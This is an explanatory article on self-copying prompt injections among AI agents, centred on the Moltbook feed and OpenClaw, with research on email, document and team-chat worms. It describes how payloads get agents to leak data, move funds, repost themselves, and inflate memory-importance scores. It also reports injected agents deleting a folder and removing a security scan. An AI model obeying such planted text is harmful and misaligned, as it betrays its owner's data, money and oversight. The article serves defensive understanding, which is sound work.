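# Prompt injection spreading between AI agents through shared social feeds

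## Agents, shared feeds and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. For some years, an attack usually had one victim at a time, as when a web page or email misled one person's chatbot or assistant. In January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened, where AI programs read and answer one another's posts. Many of these programs can also access their owners' files, email and accounts. A program that follows an instruction in a post can also repost the instruction. Researchers have since asked whether instructions could spread from program to program this way, like a computer worm, and whether any already have.

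### Agents and what they read

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to read a file, run a command, send a payment or publish a post. The program gives the model some text, and the model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and gives it all back to the model, repeating this until the model writes a reply with no request. A trick that would make a chatbot give its user a bad answer may make an agent take an action, such as sending a payment.

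Most of Moltbook's participants run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the owner's machine, takes orders through messaging apps such as Signal and Discord, and works with whichever language model the owner connects. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* documentation page, the core tools for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands are available unless the owner's settings restrict them. Owners add abilities by installing skills. Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that a skill is a zip file of written instructions with optional scripts, and that the scripts can steal cryptocurrency. *Taming OpenClaw*, a security analysis by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a small trusted core surrounded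 by third-party plugins, with a partly ambiguous border between them.

At each step, the model chooses what to do next based only on the text in its context window. That text includes the program's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned, such as a web page, an inbox or a forum thread. The program joins all this into one sequence, which the model continues. An order to forward a bank statement reaches the model as text in that sequence, whether the owner typed it or a stranger left it on a web page. Markers show where the owner's message stops and a tool's result starts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the model has only learned this weighting from examples, and nothing enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

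OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the company's own training of this kind, called Instruction Hierarchy, and concedes that the problem remains hard and unsolved.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user typing the prompt. Early attacks made a model abandon its developer's goal or print the developer's hidden instructions. These attacks mostly affected the attacker's own session, so they posed little risk to other users.

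Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the model directly. Instead, the attacker plants text in material that someone else's application is likely to retrieve. When a user's question leads the application to retrieve that material, the planted text enters the model's context window. The team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat's browser sidebar could read the open page, and instructions on the page steered the model even when the user could not see them. The team compared processing retrieved text to running untrusted code, because the text can determine which tools the model calls and how.

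OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, with a third party misleading the model much as a phishing email misleads a person. In one of its examples, hidden text in an apartment listing gets the assistant to recommend that apartment regardless of what the user asked for. In another, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email, and one of the emails gets it to find bank statements and send them to the attacker. Comparing injected text to code suggests using software to limit what the text can trigger, while comparing it to a con suggests making the model harder to fool.

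Parts of the 2023 paper look prescient. Greshake and colleagues listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave instructions. They also pointed out that a prompt could be a worm. An assistant that reads and sends email might take in an injection from one message and send it out in the next, or one application might write the injection into a memory that others share. In November 2025, less than three months before Moltbook opened, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers widely adopt prompt injection.

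An injection's payload is the set of instructions it carries, including any instruction to copy them onward. A prompt worm is an injection that makes an agent that reads it pass it on to other agents, which pass it on in turn. An infected agent is one that has taken up a payload and is set to pass it on, though researchers differ in how they test for this.

### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 after directing an AI assistant to write the code. The site looks and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topical forums called "submolts", comment on other agents' posts and upvote them. Under the site's rules, humans may view the site but not take part.

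Estimates of the site's size depend on what is counted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reported about 2.6 million registered agents in February. They also found that the number of accounts posting each day peaked during the first rush and then fell to a steady level, while the site kept producing tens of thousands of posts a day. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The two counts may not cover the same period, but together they suggest that roughly one registered account in fourteen was active. In June the site claimed about 2.9 million registrations, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. The smaller figures are a better starting point for estimating how many readers an injection could reach.

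It is also unclear how many of the accounts are agents. Li and colleagues assume that all of them are, which is too generous. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz gained access to credentials that would let an outsider pose as any agent on the site, and could also rewrite existing posts. Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, published by the security company Tenable, describes how a researcher there built a small command-line program, registered several accounts and posted as a bot, and no one seemed to notice. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability that Wiz found and in February added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person can have an AI model solve it.

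Meta bought the site in March 2026 for an undisclosed price (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). In a company post that The Decoder quotes, Meta said it was interested in the registry, which ties verified agents to human owners. At the time, Meta promised existing users only that they could keep using the site temporarily. Moltbook was still running in late 2026. In October, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta wants to link billions of its own Muse agents in a network where they work together. According to Yildirim's *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (2026), it is unclear what that collaboration will involve.

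### How an OpenClaw agent takes part

To add an agent to Moltbook, the owner asks it in a single message to read and follow an instruction file on the site. The agent saves this file, which is a skill, along with companion files about routine check-ins and private messages. It learns from the skill how to register, read, post, comment and open new submolts. It then gives the owner a link, and the owner publishes a tweet to confirm that the agent is theirs.

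The skill also includes an instruction for the agent to add an entry to its list of periodic tasks. Under that entry, if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches another file from Moltbook's site and follows whatever is in it. Willison commented that users had better hope the site's owner never turns on them and nobody breaks in. The agent therefore takes in both the site's own files, which it is meant to obey, and other agents' posts, which it is only meant to read. Both end up in the same context window.

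OpenClaw's security documentation warns owners that restricting who may message the agent is not enough, since anything the agent reads can carry hostile instructions. One warning sign it lists is text that asks the agent to read a file or web address and do exactly what it finds there, which is essentially how Moltbook signs up its members.

The agent comes back to Moltbook because of the heartbeat, a timer that wakes it for routine work without the owner asking. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and owners can change the interval or switch the timer off. At each beat, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt to read the checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. The visit to Moltbook is one item on that checklist and has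 its own longer interval, which probably explains why accounts of the timing differ. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* gives a range of 30 minutes to four hours.

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and memory in persistent files, which are ordinary text files in a folder that the agent can edit. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* sets out what most of them are for:

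| File | What it holds | When the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory | Start of every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Start of every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Start of the main, private session |
| Daily logs | Detailed notes, one file per day | The agent should read today's and yesterday's |
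| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist of routine tasks | At each heartbeat |

(HEARTBEAT.md comes from the separate heartbeat page. By the autumn of 2026 OpenClaw had dropped it from its list of standard workspace files, so the arrangement may have changed since Moltbook's first months.)

According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw pastes files such as SOUL.md into the system prompt, so the text is already there when the agent starts thinking, and the agent does not choose whether to read it. Heartbeats run in the agent's main session unless the owner sets up a separate one. With these defaults, an agent reading strangers' posts on Moltbook has the owner's recent conversation in its context window, and very likely the contents of MEMORY.md too.

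The agent treats anything written to these files as its owner's instructions. Deng and colleagues planted a made-up rule in an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory, and the agent cited the rule to refuse a harmless request. Irregular describes the same weakness in the HEARTBEAT.md checklist, where a malicious post becomes a standing task if the agent copies it in. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can update the checklist if the owner asks it to. But a post can contain the same request, and Irregular found no layer in the program that checks who made it.

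### Posted, obeyed, passed on

Discussions of Moltbook tend to run together three events that call for quite different evidence.

The text of an injection is enough to show that someone posted it. Anyone with an archive of the site can search for such texts and count them, as several groups have done, whether the poster was an agent, a script or a person. Tenable's researcher saw comments under a single post that urged agents to visit a website, replace part of their instructions or run code. The comments alone don't show whether any agent complied.

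It is much harder to tell from outside whether an agent obeyed. The agent must have read the text and then done what it asked, and an action such as sending a file to a stranger's server or editing SOUL.md need not leave any trace on the feed. Any record would be in logs on the owner's machine or with the attacker. A reply saying that the agent complied is weak evidence, because a model can claim to have run a command that it didn't run, and because a person may have written the reply. Tenable's researcher tried asking agents for details of their computers and giving them a command to run, and reported minimal success, though some agents did give away information. The researcher also saw no sign that anyone was compromising agents in bulk. However, this was one person with a handful of accounts in the site's first weeks, and the researcher expected a determined attacker to do better.

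An agent has *passed on* an injection when it has obeyed the payload and, because the payload told it to, put that payload in front of other agents. Copies on the feed don't prove that this has happened, because an agent may quote an injection to warn others without obeying it, and one person with ten accounts can post the same text ten times without any agent spreading it. An agent that obeys an injection by emptying its owner's wallet, but posts nothing, hasn't passed it on either. A worm also requires the chain to continue, with a second agent taking the payload from the first agent's post, obeying it, and passing it to a third. Each transfer from an infected agent to a new one is a hop, so an experiment that stops at the first agent measures obedience but doesn't measure any hops.

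## Why a feed read by agents with tools raises the danger

### The lethal trifecta

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent reading it can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal an owner's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read the attacker's instructions, look up the requested data and send it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any of the three abilities, for example if it has no access to private data or no way to send it out.

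Almost any tool that contacts a web server can leak data, because the request itself can carry the stolen text. According to Willison, loading an image is enough, and so is showing the user a link to click. When researchers found such vulnerabilities in commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route by which data left, but this left the model just as likely to follow planted text. Owners who combine tools from several makers don't get even that protection.

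An agent on Moltbook meets two of the three conditions just by taking part, since it reads strangers' posts and can send data out by publishing its own, which anyone can read. Whether it also has private data depends on what its owner has connected, but a personal assistant is of little use without access to mail or files. Running the agent on a separate computer protects the disk of the main one, but not an email account the agent can access. In January 2026 Willison observed that people were buying separate Mac Minis for OpenClaw so that it couldn't destroy their main computer, and then connecting it to their private email anyway.

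The trifecta is about stealing data. Irregular restated it more broadly as authority, exposure and action, which also covers spending money, deleting files and using the owner's accounts. An attacker can do these things without learning anything private. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) describes the attacker as inheriting whatever permissions the agent already had.

Both versions can be used to identify which agents an attacker could exploit, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. In 2025 Willison thought there was a very good chance that a model would follow a planted request. By early 2026 he found the newest models better at spotting and refusing such requests, but still very far from guaranteed safe.

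### One post, step by step

Suppose an attacker disguises a post as a housekeeping tip for OpenClaw agents and publishes it in a busy submolt. An agent whose owner is asleep might read it.

When the heartbeat timer fires, OpenClaw sends the model its standard prompt. The agent reads its checklist, finds that a visit to Moltbook is due and asks the site for posts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, explain that Moltbook can rank a feed by "Hot", "New" or "Top", so a post's chance of being fetched depends on its age and votes. The attack probably ends here for most agents, because they never fetch the attacker's post.

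If the post is in the batch, its text enters the context window as the result of a tool call, next to the owner's recent conversation. Running the heartbeat in a separate session would keep that conversation out, and another OpenClaw setting leaves out every standard persistent file except HEARTBEAT.md. Both settings are off by default, and the documentation recommends them mainly to cut costs. They also change only what the agent starts with, so it can still open the files with its tools.

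The model might then ignore the post, reply to it, warn others about it, or treat it as an instruction. In the last case, it requests a tool call, which the program carries out unless the owner's settings forbid it or require approval. The agent then finishes with the set phrase for "nothing needs attention", and OpenClaw drops the reply. OpenClaw's chat view also hides the heartbeat prompt, though the underlying transcript can still contain both the prompt and the reply. In the morning the owner sees nothing unusual. But the post may still be in the context window when the conversation resumes, so text that had no effect at night can influence the agent's answers the next day.

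A payload must be saved in a persistent file to outlast the session. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily agents save what they read on a feed. They built a private copy of Moltbook and had OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read a misleading post during a heartbeat. The post gave false advice, such as recommending a software version with a known security hole, but contained no instructions. When nobody asked the agents to save anything, none of them wrote the advice into long-term memory. After a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, 27% did, and after an explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md, 91% did. For these agents, at least, a payload needs either its own instruction to save it or a routine request from the owner to save the day's work.

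The last step is a new post, which may come hours later in a session with no memory beyond the agent's files. Whether the injection spreads depends a good deal on which file holds the note. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange direct messages and wiped their context between meetings. Agents that had saved a payload in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, outside the system prompt. The rate was lower mostly because those agents never mentioned the payload.

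Every payload takes this route, but what it needs from the agent depends on its aim.

An attacker can make an agent leak its owner's data if the agent has permission to read something private and has any way to send it out. With the default settings, some private text is already in the agent's context window. The attack fails if the model refuses, or if the owner has kept private accounts away from the agent. A list of approved web addresses would also help, but OpenClaw doesn't come with one. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of poisoned documents passed between assistants, OpenClaw's web-fetching tool is on by default and blocks only private and internal addresses. Even a strict list would have to include Moltbook for the agent to take part, and the agent could then publish the secret in a post.

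**Moving funds.** *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) lists drained cryptocurrency wallets among the possible results of a single malicious prompt. To move funds, an attacker needs an agent that has a payment tool, a wallet key or a logged-in account, and the authority to complete a transfer alone. A spending limit caps the loss. Requiring the owner's approval should stop the transfer if the owner is asleep and can't give it. Irregular recommends approval steps and narrowly limited credentials for sensitive operations, and warns that a sandbox by itself doesn't help when the agent inside it holds powerful credentials. An attacker can get around an approval step by asking for the wallet's key instead of a payment, if the key is in a file that the agent can read.

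**Reposting** needs only permission to post, which the owner granted by signing the agent up. An approval step is unlikely, because posting is what the agent is there to do. Reposting mostly fails for mundane reasons, such as the agent never saving the payload, forgetting it, or summarising it in its own words and losing the part that made it work. It doesn't require access to private data, so an agent with nothing worth stealing can pass a payload to one that has valuable data.

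A payload can combine these aims, but each addition gives the model another reason to refuse.

### What a feed adds to a poisoned email

An assistant that reads its owner's email can meet all three conditions too. Willison calls an inbox a perfect source of untrusted content, since an attacker can simply write to it. Zhang and colleagues compared the outside sources that a heartbeat might check, and rated email and social platforms as follows:

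| | Email inbox | Social platform |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent meets the content | High | High |
| Signs that make the content look credible | Medium | High |
| Severity of the harm | Critical | Medium |
| Cost to the attacker | Low | Low |
| Chance of escaping the owner's notice | Medium | High |
| Delivery | Sent to a chosen user | Waits for readers |

The ratings are the team's own worst-case judgments about false information, and the feed isn't rated worse in every row. The feed's main advantage for an attacker is scale. A post reaches every agent that fetches it, including agents the attacker has never heard of, whereas an attacker using email has to collect addresses first.

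Agents also read the feed with no user present. They may also read email this way, since OpenClaw's example of a heartbeat checklist includes a quick scan of the inbox. But owners read their own email too and may notice a strange message there, while few will read the hundreds of posts their agent has seen.

Votes help decide which posts agents see, and agents can vote through the same interface they use to read. An attacker can therefore include a request for upvotes in a payload. Tran mentions injections from Moltbook's first days that could push agents to upvote posts, follow accounts or make other calls to the site. An agent that refuses to send files to a stranger might still agree to an upvote because it seems harmless, and each upvote helps the post reach more agents. An attacker who controls enough accounts may not need to persuade other agents to vote. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan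 that he could register a million agents in minutes, and all of them could vote. According to Tran, the data Wiz found showed about 88 agent accounts for each human owner.

Apparent agreement affects what agents believe as well as what they see. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied who had written a misleading post and what the comments under it said. Agents were most likely to follow the bad advice when the author was a moderator and all the comments agreed. In that case, the share of misled answers ranged from 17% for an agent with a skeptical persona to 61% for one with a bold persona. A doubtful comment sharply reduced the effect, even when a moderator had written the post. An ordinary author still had considerable influence when all the comments agreed. An attacker may not be able to become a moderator, but can easily open a few accounts and have them agree with one another.

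Finally, a feed makes it easier for an infected agent to pass on the injection. To spread it by email, an agent needs permission to send mail and someone to send it to. An agent on Moltbook already has permission to post, and other agents read the feed without being contacted. Its post also stays up after the agent stops running. However, the copies of the injection are all on one site, so its operator can delete them, which nobody can do with messages spread over thousands of private mailboxes.

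### When copies multiply

Whether a payload spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects. If each infected agent publishes one copy, then for a feed:

reproduction number = readers per post × share that obey × share that repost intact

"Readers per post" counts the agents that read the copy and aren't yet infected. The second term is the share of those readers that take up the payload, and the third is the share of that group that publish a copy complete enough to work on the next reader. If the product is above 1, each round of copies tends to be larger than the last, and if it is below 1, the chain dies out.

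If, hypothetically, 200 agents read each post, 2% of them obey it, and 40% of those repost it intact, the reproduction number is 200 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 1.6. One infected agent then leads to an average of 1.6 new infections in the first round, about 2.6 in the second, 4.1 in the third, and about 110 in the tenth. At the same rates, the reproduction number exceeds 1 only when a post has more than 125 readers. With 100 readers it is 0.8, and an outbreak averages five agents in total, including the first.

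These are averages, and small outbreaks depend heavily on luck. If each reader decides independently, about 36% of chains with a reproduction number of 1.6 would still die out because no reader happened to act on the first few copies.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same condition for agents that meet in pairs. If each meeting infects the other agent with probability *p*, the payload tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/*p* others. In the example, *p* is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so 1/*p* is again 125. Agents can easily have 125 encounters through a feed, and this is the core of the theoretical case. An injection that fails on more than 99 readers in 100 can still spread if enough agents read it.

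The number of readers doesn't stay fixed, though, because each agent reads a limited number of posts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 agents, and that each reads 20 posts a day and writes one every ten days. Together they read 200,000 posts a day and write 1,000, so the average post gets 200 readers. That average depends only on how many posts an agent reads for each one it writes, so it would be the same on a site with ten times as many agents.

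A payload that makes agents write more therefore reduces the number of readers each copy gets. Once infected agents are adding 1,000 copies a day, the same 200,000 readings are spread over 2,000 posts, so each post gets 100 readers and the reproduction number falls from 1.6 to 0.8. It falls further because some of those readers have seen the payload before. Agents already infected don't count as new infections, and those that refused the first copy will probably refuse later ones. Growth would level off well before the payload reached every agent.

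If votes push one copy of the payload to the top of the feed, thousands of agents may read it while hundreds of other copies go unread. An infected agent can also paste the payload as a comment under a popular thread to reach that thread's readers.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured a reproduction number in a simulation with shared documents instead of posts. In groups of 30 assistants, those infected early on each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. The number then dropped below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The spread was very uneven, with 53% of infected assistants infecting nobody and the most prolific 20% causing 69% of the transmissions. Limited exposure held the attack back, because only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were poisoned. Reading a poisoned document infected the assistant 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

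A feed should expose more agents to the payload than the document attack did, but there is no reason to expect it to match that attack in other respects. In the document attack, a service run by the attacker put a fresh copy of the payload into each new document, so the wording didn't decay. A feed doesn't do this by itself, and when Papadopoulos and colleagues tested posts on a replica of Moltbook, the infected agents' reposts were too diluted to infect other agents. Estimates of the reproduction number also depend heavily on assumptions about contact and recovery. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected 21 to 32 for a different kind of attack, assuming five contacts per agent in each cycle and 5% of infections cleared.

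All three terms are hard to determine for Moltbook. The first is hard because an archive of posts doesn't show how many agents read each one.

### Flooding the site instead

Papadopoulos and colleagues object to the idea of a worm on a site like Moltbook because any post there can reach any agent. An attacker who wants many agents to see a payload can publish it many times with a script. Self-copying would produce the same flood of posts more slowly and less reliably.

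With the invented numbers, a script that publishes 50 posts with 200 readers each gets 10,000 readings, and if 2% of them lead an agent to obey, up to 200 agents act on the payload. A self-copying payload that starts from a single post and has a reproduction number of 1.6 would need about seven rounds of reposting to produce 50 posts, and roughly a third of such payloads would die out before then. The request to copy also makes the text more suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-replication as a sign of something wrong, even when the payload was otherwise benign.

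Older experiments only partly support the objection. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) compared payloads with and without self-copying in small teams of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, the version without self-copying did better by about 8% on average as the teams grew, because copying gave each agent one more thing to get right. For scams, malware and manipulated content, the self-copying version usually did better.

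An agent on Moltbook may also be in its owner's Discord server, a company's Slack or another site for agents. Zhang and colleagues cite a directory that listed more than 50 such destinations by February 2026. An attacker who can flood Moltbook can't post in a private company channel, but an infected agent that belongs to the channel can. Papadopoulos and colleagues make this point about companies, where an agent with valuable permissions may be reachable only through several others. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, when agents saw only local messages instead of everyone's, payloads that didn't copy themselves struggled to get past two agents, and only self-copying ones scaled further. So a payload that dies out on Moltbook, with a reproduction number of 0.8, could still enter a workplace where agents trust one another more and the number is higher.

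Copying also makes cleanup harder. The site's operator can end a flood by banning the accounts behind it and deleting their posts. A self-copying payload comes from ordinary accounts, some with good reputations, and also sits in persistent files on machines the operator can't access. If owners reset their agents one at a time, those still infected can reinfect the clean ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that most infected agents would have to be reset at once, unless someone found a way to make them immune. According to the document study, wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak while poisoned documents remain in circulation. In one of its simulations, a chain of infections stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed.

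Both replies matter most where agents belong to several networks and keep what they learn. The objection still holds for an attacker who only wants to rob agents on Moltbook, since that doesn't require a worm. If 200 agents read each post and 2% obeyed it, four agents would act on each post even if none of them reposted it.

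## Self-copying prompts in email, files and team chat

Researchers built self-copying prompts two years before Moltbook opened, for agents that chatted in pairs, answered email or worked in teams. In some of these experiments, software stored the attack and delivered it again unchanged, so the model could not garble it. In others, the model had to reproduce the text itself, as an agent reposting on a feed usually would.

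### The experiments of 2024

The models behind the 2024 results have long since been replaced, so the infection rates are weak evidence about current agents, but later work still builds on the designs.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran by far the largest test, with up to a million simulated agents. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, which takes images as well as text, and kept a short chat history and an album of recent images. In each round, the program randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a plan for the chat, and the program picked the image in the questioner's album that best matched it. The questioner asked about that image, the answerer replied, and the program saved the image in the answerer's album.

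The team doctored a single image so that the software would pick it whatever the plan was, and so that it would make questioners ask harmful questions and answerers give harmful answers. They put it in one agent's album and took no further action. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected, meaning that they carried the image and behaved harmfully.

Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an attack dies out. Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, *β* the chance that a carrier passes it on when it is the questioner, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. Then:

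dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections, which happen only when the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't. There is one chat for every two agents. The second term counts recoveries. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, and otherwise it falls to zero. A carrier is the questioner in half of the rounds and keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so early in an outbreak it infects about *β*/(2*γ*) others. This reproduction number equals 1 when *β* = 2*γ*. If every transfer works and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

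The setup accounted for much of the attack's speed. Software passed the image along as a file, so copies didn't degrade, and the rules of the chat made every questioner show its partner an image. All the agents ran on the same model, so an image tuned to that model could work on any of them. A forum where agents on different models write their own posts gives an attacker none of these advantages.

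A month later, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented a self-copying email named Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. Their target was an email assistant, built for the experiment, that answered incoming mail automatically. The assistant used retrieval: for each new message, it searched a database of the user's past mail and added the *k* most relevant emails to the context window before asking the model for a reply.

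The attack begins with an email to the first victim, whose assistant stores it in a database. It can stay there until someone else writes about something that the assistant's search treats as related. The search then retrieves the attacker's email as background. The email instructs the model to copy these instructions into its reply, along with any email addresses and phone numbers it can see. The reply goes to the person who wrote in, and that person's assistant stores it in its own database. An infected assistant never starts a conversation, so each hop requires an incoming email.

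Cohen and colleagues tested this on 50 real emails from one author's account, 25 received and 25 sent. They used each received email in turn as the new message and put the other 49 in the database with the attacker's email. An attempt succeeded if the search found the attacker's email and the reply contained an exact copy of the instructions plus at least one piece of private data. They repeated the test with ten values of *k*.

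| Model | Old emails added (*k*) | Search found the attacker's email | Reply held an exact copy and private data | Emails received per new infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | 2–5 |

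With more old emails in the context window, the attacker's email was more likely to be among them, but the model was less likely to follow it exactly. The last column probably overstates the attack's success, because the database held only 50 emails and at *k* = 50 the program added them all. In an inbox of thousands, the search could rank many more emails above the attacker's.

A January 2025 revision of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five of the messages generated in one configuration infected a new assistant. *AgentWorm* criticises earlier self-copying attacks as single-hop, which seems unfair to the revised study, because Cohen and colleagues examined how the worm's performance changed with the number of hops. But its complaint about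 simplified assistants is reasonable, since Cohen's team built the target application and ran the victims as virtual machines on their own laptops.

In Morris II, the model copied the prompt into its output. The database stored the payload, the search determined when it was retrieved, and the auto-reply feature sent it without anyone's approval. The team also built a version that didn't depend on retrieval, in which an image attachment carried the prompt. The model's output determined what the program did next with the email, so processing the image could directly cause the program to forward the message. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the text attack on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked.

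*Prompt Infection*, from October 2024, relied more on the models themselves to copy the prompt. In its main test, a small team of agents works through a user's task in sequence. The first reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others do jobs such as summarising or editing. The payload in the document instructs each agent to drop its own task, do a job suited to its role, add any useful data to a running note, and repeat the whole text for the next agent. To steal data, the payload has to reach an agent that can read the user's records and then one that can write code to send them out. For scams and malicious links, the last agent leaves out the instructions, so the user sees only the scam message or link.

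When the software showed every agent the team's full message history, the payload could still spread past an agent that failed to copy it. When agents saw only messages from the agents before them, one failure broke the chain, and success rates were about 20% lower.

Lee and Tiwari also looked at why attacks failed. For self-copying payloads, GPT-4o ignored the attack in 66% of its failures, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which more often garbled the payload or did nothing useful. The attack still succeeded more often on GPT-4o, because when GPT-4o acted on the payload, it carried out the instructions more accurately.

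In a second test, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. The researchers infected the first agent by overwriting its standing instructions, so the test doesn't show whether a stranger's text could have infected it. The payload reached all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 turns, all 20 in 6.3, and all 50 in about 11. Infecting five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, roughly as expected if the spread is exponential at first and slows as uninfected agents run out.

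This spread depended on raising the payload's importance score. At each turn, the program gave an agent the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with a language model rating importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the original payload an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. The researchers then added a line asking any model that rated the memory to give it the top score. GPT-4o consistently gave this version a 10, and it spread throughout the town. Agents could copy either version, but only when the program retrieved it from memory again.

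### Colleagues, code and documents

Peigné-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated agents working together on a shared objective and let an attacker compromise one of them. The models then copied malicious instructions into their messages to one another, spreading them over several hops. Defenses that reduced the spread also tended to make the agents worse at collaborating, which is the "tax" in the title.

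Payloads can also travel in files that people share. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration aimed at AI coding assistants. It stored its payload in git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code and history, and used them to spread it.

In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a self-copying attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, explains that the attacker hides instructions in tiny white text on a white background. Readers can't see the text, but Copilot still processes it because it strips out colour and font size first. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot may follow the instructions and also copy them into the draft, which can then infect further documents without the original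 file.

Here, too, the model copies the prompt, but a person has to choose an infected document as source material each time. That probably slows the spread, though colleagues may have good reason to trust the file carrying the payload. Willison noted that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published, and still had no mitigation for this whole class of attack. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the attack survived both a patch and a model upgrade.

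### What OpenAI's automated attacker found

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", which came out of its work with GPT-Red. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that sends a prompt to a target model, observes the response and tries again. In June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI added a condition to GPT-Red's goals. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the injection also had to make the target repeat it on a public output channel.

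In the simplest example, a user asked the agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange the next session. The email contained a hidden request to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, with a made-up technical reason for quoting it. The agent did both, so its reply carried the request to the next reader.

Other attacks did more damage. In one, a user asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from a dataset that contained a fake system warning. The warning led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes another attack disguised as a compaction note, the kind of summary that an agent writes when a session grows too long for its context window. In response, the agent removed a security scan from a build script. Cross lists code comments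 among the places where agents copied an injection.

In the most elaborate case, a trail of Slack messages that each seemed relevant led the agent away from the user's task. The agent then sent messages to recipients the attacker had specified and reposted the injection. CBINEWS calls this attack multi-hop, where each hop was a step in one agent's reading. The payload never passed to a second agent.

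The attacker in the email and file cases was a GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the targets were internal research versions of that model. In the Slack case, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the attack, and the target was also GPT-5.5.

All the published examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents, and all the tools were simulated. OpenAI had seen no sign of these injections outside its training and evaluation environments, including in real security incidents. The company has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals, and expects future models to resist it better.

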